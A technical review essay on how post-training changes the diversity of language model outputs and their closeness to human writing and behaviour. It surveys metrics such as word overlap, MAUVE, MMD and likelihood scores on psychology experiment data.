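When a question has no single correct answer, researchers need another way to separate useful responses from the rest. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether the information lost after fine-tuning was worth keeping. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base model Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat on 434 controversial yes/no questions and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice, drawing five responses per question at a temperature of 0.5.

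The chat model's responses were much more alike as measured by word overlap, which is the number of word stems two responses share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones. The chat model's responses were also about eleven times as long on the controversial questions and nearly four times as long on the open-ended ones.

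Length alone can raise this measure. If two responses each use 20 words drawn at random from 200 relevant ones, they share about 2 of the 38 words that appear in either, for a score of 0.05. If each uses 100 of the 200, they share about 50 of 150, for a score of 0.33. Length cannot fully explain the scores, though, because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave much shorter answers than Llama 2 Chat to the controversial questions and still scored 0.45.

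Lake and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to rate how helpful each base-model response was, and whether the chat model's response covered its content. The base-model responses whose content the chat model left out were usually unhelpful. One was a block of data instead of an answer. On the controversial questions, the base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", while the chat model more often presented both sides. Lake and colleagues conclude that quality control and longer answers that combine several views explain most of the apparent loss of diversity.

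This is good evidence that someone who asks Llama 2 Chat for information loses little by asking only once. The evidence is weaker for rare views, which five samples at a low temperature will often miss. The helpfulness ratings may also understate what the base model offered. Its responses to the controversial questions were short and often badly organised, so a judge may have marked down an unusual but useful point because of the writing around it.

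The explanation also does not extend to every task. An answer can list three arguments, but a story that followed three different plots would be a different kind of story. Even for opinions, a response that gives both sides does not show how many people hold each view. Lake and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that fine-tuned models handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings.

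### More working programs, more duplicates

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated generated code so that they would not need a language model as a judge. Each of their 108 prompts described input data and asked for a function to process it, without specifying what the function should do. They sampled 32 programs per prompt and ran them all on the same test inputs. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every input. Two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs were identical on every input.

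This design can show a gain and a loss at once. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, and each does something different. A model with further training writes 28 valid programs out of 32, and they do 14 different things. The second model's valid programs duplicate each other's behavior more often, but they still cover four more behaviors than the first model's.

The real models followed this pattern. The table shows effect sizes, which are differences between averages divided by the spread of the scores. A positive number means diversity was higher after further training. "Preference-tuned" covers models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning.

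| Change from SFT | Code, all programs | Code, valid programs only | Stories, weighted by quality | Stories, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To preference-tuned models | +0.77 | −1.31 | +1.54 | −2.39 |
| To reinforcement learning only | +2.49 | −3.12 | +2.76 | −4.67 |

The further-trained models produced more duplicates among their valid programs, but they produced so many more valid programs that overall diversity rose. For DPO alone, the rise on code was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the reinforcement learning models compared with SFT had also been trained with DPO, so the last row measures the effect of a sequence of stages, not of reinforcement learning alone.

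For stories, a language model judged both quality and similarity, and each pair's weighted score is the product of the two quality scores and the pair's dissimilarity. Quality counts twice, so it has a lot of influence. If both stories' quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while their dissimilarity halves from 0.8 to 0.4, the score still rises from 0.20 to 0.32. A reader who cares more about variety could reasonably weight the same stories differently and reach the opposite conclusion.

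The paper's code score can also mislead, because it counts a valid program and a failed one as different. A model would score about 0.5 if half its programs crashed and all its valid programs were identical. The paper also defines a simple count of distinct valid programs, which does not have this problem.

The column for all programs is the relevant one for someone who samples 32 programs and keeps what works. For anyone who can easily generate thousands and discard the failures, the relevant column is valid programs only, where further training reduced variety.

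### Training data or training method

In theory, the diversity of an SFT model's outputs depends almost entirely on its training data, because an ideal SFT model reproduces the distribution of its examples. The two rounds of SFT in Olmo 3 are consistent with this. The first round used answers from two teacher models and removed 62 per cent of the base model's diversity. The second used answers from a wider range of sources and restored more than a third of that loss. It also removed the reasoning traces and added new kinds of task, so the wider range of sources may not be the only reason diversity recovered.

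Differences in the SFT data may also explain why Kirk and colleagues found a sharp drop at RLHF while Think had its largest drop at SFT. Kirk and colleagues trained their SFT model on summaries that accompanied some 120,000 Reddit posts, so its examples probably varied a great deal, whereas Think was trained on the answers of two models.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, varied the sources of model-written training data and found that more diverse sources reduced the collapse. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to SFT data that are much less varied than pre-training text. It also finds that the problem gets worse with scale, so results from 7-billion-parameter models may understate the loss in larger ones.

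Different preference data can make DPO increase diversity, so a fall in diversity after ordinary DPO is not an unavoidable result of its objective. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) collected responses from both a base model and its assistant version, and had the assistant rewrite the base model's responses. They then built preference pairs that favoured the more unusual of two responses of similar quality. DPO on these pairs raised the number of distinct answers on *NoveltyBench* by 134 per cent for Qwen3-4B, 33 per cent for OLMo-3-7B and 44 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the original assistants.

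The training method still affects how much outputs narrow. In the experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning made nearly every model choose only one of two equally rewarded numbers, even though the data did not favor either one. Kirk and colleagues' test with the best of 16 summaries also points to the training algorithm, because the reward model was the same.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the data determine when a model loses diversity but not its final level of diversity, because Think and Instruct finished at 38 and 34 per cent. Their design doesn't support that conclusion, because Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and the two lines shared many DPO prompts and the same RLVR stage. Any of these could explain the similar results. The paper leaves direct tests of the training data to future work. Such a test would train copies of one checkpoint with SFT,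 DPO and RLHF, using a narrow and a varied version of the same data for each method.

It would also need metrics that measure more than wording and topic. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) examined how stories open and how their emotional tone rises and falls. Both became more uniform even with a training method designed to preserve diversity.

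## Comparing generated text with human-written text

Human-written text comes without the probabilities of the process that produced it, so researchers have to compare samples of human text with samples from the model. They can still use the model to assign probabilities to the human text. This gives the model's cross-entropy on that text but not the KL divergence, because nobody knows the entropy of human writing.

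Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* by also scoring the model's own samples. A model that matches people should give their text about the same average log probability as its own. In the survey example, where people answer 60/30/10 and the model 95/4/1, the average of $-\log q$ is 0.22 nats on the model's answers and 1.46 on people's, so the model fails the test. Kang and colleagues had seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions write the next user message in real conversations. The two averages were nearly equal for the base models, but the instruction-tuned models gave human messages much lower probability than their own.

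A model can score the same on human-written and generated text even when the two have different distributions. For example, a model that picks each of the three survey answers equally often scores 1.10 nats on both sets of answers, even though people do not choose the three equally often. The methods below compare the texts themselves.

### Counting words and grammatical forms

The simplest method counts how often each word appears. If word $w$ makes up a share $p_w$ of the human text and $q_w$ of the model's, one distance between the piles is

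$$d = \sqrt{\sum_w (p_w - q_w)^2}$$

Common words contribute most to this distance. Suppose a model raises one word from 5 to 6 per cent of its text and another from 1 to 162 uses per million words. The first change adds nearly 4,000 times as much to the squared distance, though readers are more likely to notice the second. In *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, the developer Rosmine (2026) found that ten very common tokens, including "the", "is" and the full stop, made up 87 per cent of the squared distance between a fine-tuned model's text and human text.

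Dividing a word's rate in model text by its rate in human text highlights rare words. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) split thousands of human texts, from academic papers to television scripts, into two consecutive pieces of about 500 words. They gave the first piece to six models, had each write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the second piece. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of its texts.

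A high ratio can also come from a single odd text. The base model Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times. Counting how many texts contain a word helps distinguish widespread overuse from repetition in a single text.

The instruction-tuned models also used present participial clauses, as in "she left, closing the door", at two to five times the human rate, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at one and a half to two times the human rate. The Llama base models stayed much closer to human rates for both, and larger models were no more human-like than smaller ones. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a Llama 3.1 base model came closest to human style overall. In that benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well as a text completer at temperature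 1 but came second to last at temperature 0, so a stylistic ranking can depend heavily on the sampling settings.

The models in each Llama pair share the same pre-training, which suggests that the difference between them comes from post-training. Reinhart and colleagues cannot say which post-training stage is responsible, because developers have not published enough about these stages. Human feedback is one possible cause, and Juzek and Ward (2025) examine its influence on overused words in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says RLHF is probably the main cause of the "not X but Y" construction. The paper describes this as an inference, because its measurements compare people only with instruction-tuned models.

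Base models also differ from people on some measures. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, used a formal grammar of English to parse the opening paragraphs of news articles. The journalists used a wider range of sentence constructions than any model. For word types, which the grammar defines by how a word combines with others, base models from 2023 had the widest range, ahead of the journalists, and newer instruction-tuned models had a much narrower range. The older and newer models were not matched pairs and had different prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* found that sentence length varied less in text from six models than in human news writing. Gude and colleagues describe all six as base models.

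### MAUVE

Word counts and grammar say little about content. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced a score that compares the content of two piles in three steps:

1. An embedding model produces an embedding of every text.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings from both piles together into groups of similar texts, 500 by default.
3. The researcher counts the share of each pile that falls in each group.

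The result is two distributions over the same groups, $P$ for people and $Q$ for the model. Because an empty group can make the KL divergence infinite, MAUVE compares each distribution with a mixture of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$. Each value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives one point:

$$\big(\exp(-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, R_\lambda)),\ \exp(-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R_\lambda))\big)$$

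These points trace a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. The score is 1 when the two distributions are equal and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The constant $c$, usually 5, controls how fast the score falls.

If we treat the three survey answers as groups, the 95/4/1 model has a MAUVE score of 0.68. With a top-p of 0.9, the same model always answers "often" and scores 0.41, although its forward KL is infinite.

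Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on GPT-2 with 5,000 texts per setting. Greedy decoding, which produces very repetitive text, scored 0.02, plain sampling 0.88 and top-p sampling 0.94. They also built nonsense text with the same perplexity, a measure based on average log probability, as human text, and it scored 0.06. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, MAUVE's ranking correlated at 0.95 with people's judgements of which text was more human-like. Changing the embedding model or the number of groups altered the scores but hardly changed the rankings, so scores are comparable only when the settings are the same.

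Kang and colleagues used MAUVE on three collections of conversations. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the instruction-tuned versions scored substantially lower. The base models received each conversation as plain text, while the instruction-tuned ones were told to simulate the user, so the difference in prompts may explain some of the gap.

### Precision and recall

A single score cannot distinguish a model that leaves out things people write from one that writes things people would not. Precision is the share of the model's texts that belong to kinds people write, and recall is the share of human texts that belong to kinds the model writes. Suppose people write five kinds of story equally often. A model that writes only four of them has a recall of 80%, while a model that writes all five but produces gibberish a fifth of the time has a precision of 80%.

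| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each kind of story | 25% for four kinds, 0% for the fifth | 16% for all five kinds |
| Gibberish | 0% | 20% |
| Precision | 100% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 100% |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| MAUVE | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The two models are equally far from human-written text by total variation and MAUVE, but they need opposite corrections. Model X has the fault researchers expect from a narrow assistant, while model Y has the fault they expect from a base model.

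These definitions of precision and recall measure only whether a kind of text occurs at all. The 95/4/1 survey model would score 100 per cent on both, because it at least occasionally gives every answer that people give. The two coordinates of the MAUVE curve are softer versions that also account for each kind's share of the text. Pillutla and colleagues looked at them separately for Grover, a model that writes news, and found that top-p sampling had slightly better precision but worse recall than plain sampling.

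### Maximum mean discrepancy

MAUVE ignores differences between texts in the same group. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids grouping by comparing texts in pairs. It needs a kernel $k$, a function that is 1 for identical texts and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. With $m$ human texts $x_i$ and $n$ model texts $y_j$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

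The first two terms are the average similarity within each pile, and the last is twice the average similarity between the piles. If the piles come from the same distribution, the terms nearly cancel.

Suppose we describe each text only by the number of questions it contains. Two human texts contain 0 and 2 questions, and two model texts contain 1 each, so both sets average 1. With the kernel $k(x,y) = \exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$, texts that differ by 0, 1 or 2 questions have similarities of 1, 0.61 and 0.14. If we include each text's similarity to itself, the average similarity is 0.57 among the human texts, 1 among the model texts and 0.61 between the two sets. The squared MMD is $0.57 + 1 - 2 \times 0.61 = 0.35$. It is well above zero because the model texts are more alike than the human texts, which comparing the averages would not show.

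The kernel also has a width, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Researchers often base it on the median distance between texts. MMD values are not comparable between studies that use different features, embeddings or widths.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva et al., 2026) calculates MMD from 67 grammatical features instead of embeddings. It compares text from seven instruction-tuned models with human text in conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, stories and news, using 600 texts per sample. The squared MMD between two samples of human text rarely exceeded about 0.0025. Between model and human text, it was higher than this for every model and every kind of writing, even with up to three human examples in the prompt.

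Features of the models' text varied less than those of human text in four of the five kinds of writing, but more in conversation. The ranking of models also depended on the kind of writing. Qwen models were closest to people in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B was closest in academic writing and how-to articles. An average over all five kinds would hide both results. The study included no base models, so it does not show how much of the difference between model and human text came from post-training.

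### Training a classifier to separate the piles

Researchers can also train a classifier on part of each pile and test whether it can tell the remaining texts apart. With piles of equal size, the best possible accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance. In the survey example, the distance of 0.35 means that nobody could identify the source of a single answer more than 67.5 per cent of the time. Read in the other direction, a classifier that is right 75 per cent of the time on new texts implies a total variation of at least 0.5. A classifier that fails proves much less, because a better one might succeed. Length matters as well, since small differences add up over a long text.

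Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers on grammatical features to distinguish each model's text from human text. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were typically 93 to 98 per cent accurate. A simpler method did about as well on the instruction-tuned models but was only about 75 per cent accurate on the Llama base models, whose text was harder to recognise but still clearly different from human text. The classifiers did not transfer well to other material. Those trained on base-model text did no better than guessing on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5.

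People are poor classifiers for this purpose if they judge one pair of texts at a time. Kang and colleagues discuss a test in which judges mistook a GPT model for the human 70 per cent of the time. Reversing every verdict would give 70 per cent accuracy, so the judges could detect a difference between the model's replies and people's, even though they drew the wrong conclusion from it. A model could win such comparisons by always giving the most typically human reply, with no variety.

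These differences persist in newer models. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) plotted reviews by people and by six models, and each model's reviews formed a separate cluster. GPT 5.2's reviews were among the four models' reviews farthest from the human ones. The plot uses t-SNE, which keeps similar texts together but distorts longer distances, so it is better evidence that the models differ from people than of how much they differ.

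### Human, base and aligned continuations

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how the original author, a base model and an aligned (post-trained) model continued the same human-written openings. The study used 100 openings each from scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. It kept only model continuations within 20 per cent of the length of the human one.

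Their first measure was overlap with a large collection of public text, nearly all of it from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting at that word that also appeared in the collection, then averaged the lengths. If the collection contained the whole of a five-word continuation, the runs would be 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 words long, and their average would be 3.

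| Average matching run, in words | Human | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

In every domain, human texts overlapped most with the collection and aligned models' texts least. Among the essays, runs of at least ten matching words covered 52 per cent of the human texts, 13 per cent of the base models' and 8 per cent of the aligned models'. The human figures are probably too high, because the collection includes some of the sources of the human texts, such as the website that supplied the essays, so an essay could match its own copy. The comparison between base and aligned models is more informative, although a base model that had memorised a source would also have higher overlap. Low overlap does not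 indicate bad writing, because original sentences also have low overlap.

The second measure was the share of texts that commercial and open-source detectors flagged as AI-written. Pangram flagged 98.5 per cent of the aligned texts and 9.2 per cent of the base texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5 and 2.9 per cent. All but one of the detectors flagged aligned text more often than base text, and the exception also had a high rate of false alarms on human text.

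A detector score is only a proxy for distance from human writing. Most AI text in circulation comes from assistants, so a detector may have learned to recognise assistant text and miss other machine text. Low detection rates for base models therefore do not show that their text matches human writing, and Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers could often recognise base-model text after training on it. Anand and colleagues ranked the detectors by how well they separated aligned text from human text. This favours detectors that flag a lot of aligned text, so it is unsurprising that the highest-ranked ones showed the largest gaps.

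Anand and colleagues removed degenerate texts from the base models' outputs and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help choose among the rest. This keeps obvious failures from determining the result, but it also means the detection rates describe the base models' better outputs rather than their full distribution.

The prompts also differed, since base models continued plain text while aligned models received a chat instruction with the topic and a required opening. When the researchers gave three pairs of models the same plain-text prompt, the aligned model's detection rate was still higher by 31 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. The prompt format therefore explains only some of the gap.

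### After fine-tuning on human text

If post-training moves models away from human writing, SFT on human text should move them back toward it. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on people's social media posts came closer to human posts than models that were only prompted. On one similarity measure for English posts, the fine-tuned models scored 0.90 and the prompted models scored 0.84.

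Ideal SFT would reproduce the distribution of its training text. Fine-tuning can come close on survey questions with a few fixed answers, but long texts can differ in far more ways. Rosmine fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on about 185,000 web documents and compared their outputs with 2,000 documents kept out of training. The table gives the best score for each measure over many training and sampling settings. MMD is computed on embeddings, and the last column shows how often GPT-5.4-mini preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the human text.

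| Model size | MAUVE | MMD | Word-frequency distance | Preferred to human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.997 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 13.5% |
| 8 billion | 0.996 | 0.041 | 0.0040 | 18.5% |
| 14 billion | 0.997 | 0.037 | 0.0039 | 24.5% |

All three models had almost perfect MAUVE scores, while MMD fell by about a fifth from the smallest model to the largest. This may be partly because three quarters of the prompts included an outline of the document, so even a small model would write on the right topics and fill MAUVE's groups in nearly the right proportions. Differences within a group would still affect MMD. A larger scaling constant $c$ would spread out the MAUVE scores, but Rosmine notes that it would also increase the random variation between runs.

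The preference test measures which text a judge prefers, rather than how close generated text is to human writing. Claude 4.6 and GPT 5.4, which were not fine-tuned on these documents, won 94 and 98 per cent of their comparisons with human text, but their MMDs were 0.16 and 0.11, about four and three times that of the largest fine-tuned model. The judge may favour text by language models, and even a fair judge would be assessing quality, which is different from similarity to human text.

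The best temperature also depended on the measure. Word frequencies were closest to human text at a temperature of 1, but lower temperatures gave the best results on MMD and judge preference.

| Share of texts with | Human | SFT at 0.7 | SFT at 0.8 | SFT at 0.9 | SFT at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sentences in a row starting with the same word | 17.4% | 53.3% | 43.8% | 29.9% | 16.3% |
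| Non-English characters | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 9.1% | 36.5% |

At a temperature of 0.7, the model was three times as likely as people to repeat sentence openings. At a temperature of 1, it repeated them about as often as people do, but more than a third of its texts contained stray foreign characters. No temperature in the table matched people on both measures, whereas a model that had learned the training distribution exactly would do so at a temperature of 1.

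There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Rosmine sells a training service based on an alternative to SFT whose algorithm is unpublished, and so has a commercial interest in showing that SFT falls short. The Qwen3 models had already been instruction-tuned, so some patterns in their output may come from earlier training. Rosmine used them because models fine-tuned directly from base models followed the prompts poorly. Rosmine also doesn't report the MMD between two samples of human text, so it is unclear how much of the 0.037 is noise.

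SFT can leave a measurable gap between a model's output and its own training text, even with no preference training after it. Doubling the training set from half to all of the documents barely changed the MMD of the 14-billion-parameter model, which was 0.037 with half and 0.038 with all. The counts of repeated openings and foreign characters come with human figures for comparison and need no embedding model or judge.

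## Testing how well a model predicts human behaviour

Psychology experiments record what each participant saw and did, so researchers can use them to compare language models with human behaviour, not only human writing. Researchers turn each record into a plain-text transcript, give a model the transcript up to one response, and measure the probability the model assigns to the participant's actual response.

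In one such transcript, a participant had to decide whether compound words exist, pressing E for yes and R for no. The participant pressed R for "bunkpunk", but also for "seaplane", which is a real word. To predict people well, a model has to assign some probability to mistakes like this, even though a good assistant would answer correctly.

### From predicted responses to forward KL

The usual score is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL):

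$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the participant's response at step $t$, $h_t$ is everything in the transcript before it, and $q$ is the model's probability. If a model gives a participant's four responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, its NLL is 0.68 nats. Giving each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, so this model is barely better than chance.

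Over many participants, the NLL approaches a cross-entropy, which splits into human entropy and forward KL:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{NLL}] = \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[H(p(\cdot \mid h)) + \mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h))\big]$$

where $p(\cdot \mid h)$ is the distribution of people's responses after history $h$. Since the human entropy is the same for every model, a model with a lower expected NLL has a lower forward KL to human behaviour.

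Suppose that at some point in a gambling task, 70 per cent of people choose the left-hand machine. A model that predicts 70 per cent has an expected NLL of 0.61 nats, which is the entropy of the human choices and the lowest possible score. A model that predicts 95 per cent scores 0.93, worse than a model that predicts 50 per cent, although it correctly identifies the more popular choice.

In a real experiment, nobody knows this lowest score. After ten trials, almost every participant has a different history of choices and outcomes, so researchers see only one response to each history and cannot estimate how much people's responses to the same history would vary.

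Any model's expected NLL is an upper bound on the human entropy, so the best models' scores give a rough estimate of that entropy. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned language models of very different sizes on choices from 160 experiments. On new participants in those experiments, their eight main models all scored between 0.51 and 0.54 nats, which may mean they had reached a limit. On experiments outside the training set, the same models' scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.03 nats. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the apparent limit on new participants may come from the training method rather than from human behaviour.

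### Base and post-trained models on Psych-201

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They built a dataset, Psych-201, from transcripts contributed by other researchers. It contains 25,906,599 responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, on topics including gambling, memory, moral judgement, economic games and language. They scored base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on participants held out for testing.

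The base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison. Binz and colleagues report the gap as an effect size, Cohen's $d$, where $s$ is the spread of the individual scores:

$$d = \frac{\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{post-trained}} - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{base}}}{s}$$

The average $d$ across experiments was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models, which also accept images. These effects are small by the usual conventions. If the scores followed bell curves, a $d$ of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the instruction-tuned model was worse than a random score from the base model 53 per cent of the time.

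The spread $s$ is large partly because some responses are easy for both models to predict and others are hard for both, so $d$ can be small even when the difference between the models is consistent. In an earlier study of similar data, described below, a $d$ of 0.20 corresponded to 0.14 nats per response. If the same ratio held here, a $d$ of 0.11 would correspond to about 0.08 nats per response. Over a session of 100 responses, the base model would then assign the participant's full set of choices about two thousand times the probability that the instruction-tuned model does.

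The gap has grown in the Qwen family. For instruction-tuned models, the average $d$ was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so the gap may have widened only because the instruction-tuned models improved less. It does not necessarily mean that newer instruction-tuned models predict people worse than older ones did.

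Post-training reduced the fit in every domain, most in reasoning and psycholinguistics (the study of how people process language). Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language. On reasoning tasks, people rely on rules of thumb and make predictable errors, which training for correct answers would remove. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the training. The study also does not separate the effects of SFT from those of DPO or reinforcement learning, since most assistants have been through more than one of these.

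### Overconfidence and prompt format

Post-training often makes a model more certain, and the gambling example shows that certainty alone can raise the NLL. But greater certainty alone would not change a model's most probable response, or how often that response matches the participant's choice. In the example, the 70 per cent and 95 per cent models are both right 70 per cent of the time. Binz and colleagues therefore measured this accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of options. Post-trained models were less accurate too, so they must sometimes favour different responses. Overconfidence may still account for part of the gap in NLL, and fitting a temperature to each model before comparing NLLs would show how much.

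The main results use plain transcripts, which could also put the instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage because they normally receive a chat template. But adding each model's default template made their predictions worse, most of all for Qwen3. The reported gap was therefore measured in the format that suits these models better.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested the effect of prompt format more thoroughly. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money. The base model's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's in 22. Base models still did better about five times as often as post-trained models when both received plain text, and also when both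 received the post-trained model's chat template.

The result reversed when there was no history to learn from.

| Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games with a single round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

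Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves predictions towards what people ought to do. In single-round games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. People's choices in those games also followed the equilibrium fairly well. In games with several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and react to an opponent's record, and the base models predicted this behaviour better.

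This seems to conflict with Psych-201, where base models had the advantage in every domain. Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. A Psych-201 transcript includes the participant's own earlier choices, even when the task is a series of separate gambles. The lottery test included no such history, and it compared the model's predictions with the share of about 30 people who chose each option. Correlation is also more lenient than NLL, since it would be perfect even if a model's probabilities were always half the human ones.

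One weakness of the games is that the participants played against language models. Most participants did not know this, but people might still behave differently against human opponents.

### Describing the participant

Many researchers try to make a model's answers more human by telling it whom to imitate. Binz and colleagues tested whether this helps predict individuals' behaviour. They began each transcript with a short interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, where available.

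The details made almost no difference, with effects ranging from $d = -0.02$ (a slight harm) to $d = 0.02$ (a slight benefit). The effect was small even in experiments on child and adolescent development, where age is known to matter. One reason may be that the transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, which are better evidence of their choices than age or nationality. The test also provides little evidence about whether descriptions help to reproduce a group's average answers.

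A person's behaviour in a different task seems more useful. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people each complete several decision tasks, then trained a model to predict a participant's choices in one task from their choices in another. On new participants, the model predicted choices better than both language models without this training and an earlier model of human choices. Part of the gain came from training on these particular tasks, but the gain also depended on giving the model the right person's record, so the model was using information about the individual.

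### Fine-tuning on human choices

Despite the Psych-201 results, Centaur shows that fine-tuning does not always make a model less like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made Centaur for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* by fine-tuning the base model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201, which has about 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. The training loss counted only the participants' responses. This is SFT with human behaviour as the examples, so it directly minimises the forward KL that the likelihood test measures.

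On new participants in the same experiments, NLL fell from 0.58 nats for Llama to 0.44 for Centaur, the $d$ of 0.20 mentioned above. Models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks averaged 0.56. Centaur also improved on Llama in experiments that were not in its training data:

| New experiment | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.63 | 0.51 |
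| Gambling task with three options | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.92 | 1.65 |

The 2026 study repeated the test on Psych-201 tasks outside Centaur's training set and found an average improvement of $d = 0.28$, with a standard error of 0.10. The size of the improvement is uncertain, but its direction is clearly opposite to the effect of ordinary post-training. Since SFT on human choices made a base model more like people, the loss in assistants must come from what developers train them to do, not from fine-tuning itself. Centaur's training was also much lighter than an assistant's, adding only 0.15 per cent to the model's parameters. A closer comparison would be to train copies of one base model in the same way, some on human choices and some on an assistant's responses.

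Training on human choices transfers less well in smaller models. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data as Centaur. All fourteen predicted new participants in familiar experiments better than Qwen3 14B, the best base model in the study, but only three beat it on eighteen unfamiliar experiments from Psych-201.

Oh and Gobet also checked whether the models were just continuing patterns in each person's choices, as critics of Centaur had suggested. When they hid the content of the stimuli and the feedback but left the choices visible, the models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and predicted worse than chance. The models were therefore using the details of the task.

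### Reading times

An older line of research tests models on how long people take to read each word. People tend to slow down at unexpected words, and a word's surprisal, $-\log_2 q(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$, is higher when the model gives the word a lower probability. Researchers first predict reading times from word length and frequency, then add surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves. A larger improvement means that the model's probabilities are closer to readers' expectations.

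The evidence is mixed on whether base models predict reading times better than instruction-tuned ones, although Binz and colleagues cite this research as showing that they do. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) tested 26 models on two collections of English reading times. For the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, which have matched base and instruction-tuned versions, tuning improved the fit of surprisal to reading times in eight of ten comparisons. With the entropy of the next-word distribution instead of surprisal, tuning worsened the fit in 13 of 20 comparisons. GPT-3.5 models did worse than GPT-3 davinci-002 on both collections, but these are not matched pairs, as the davinci dispute showed.

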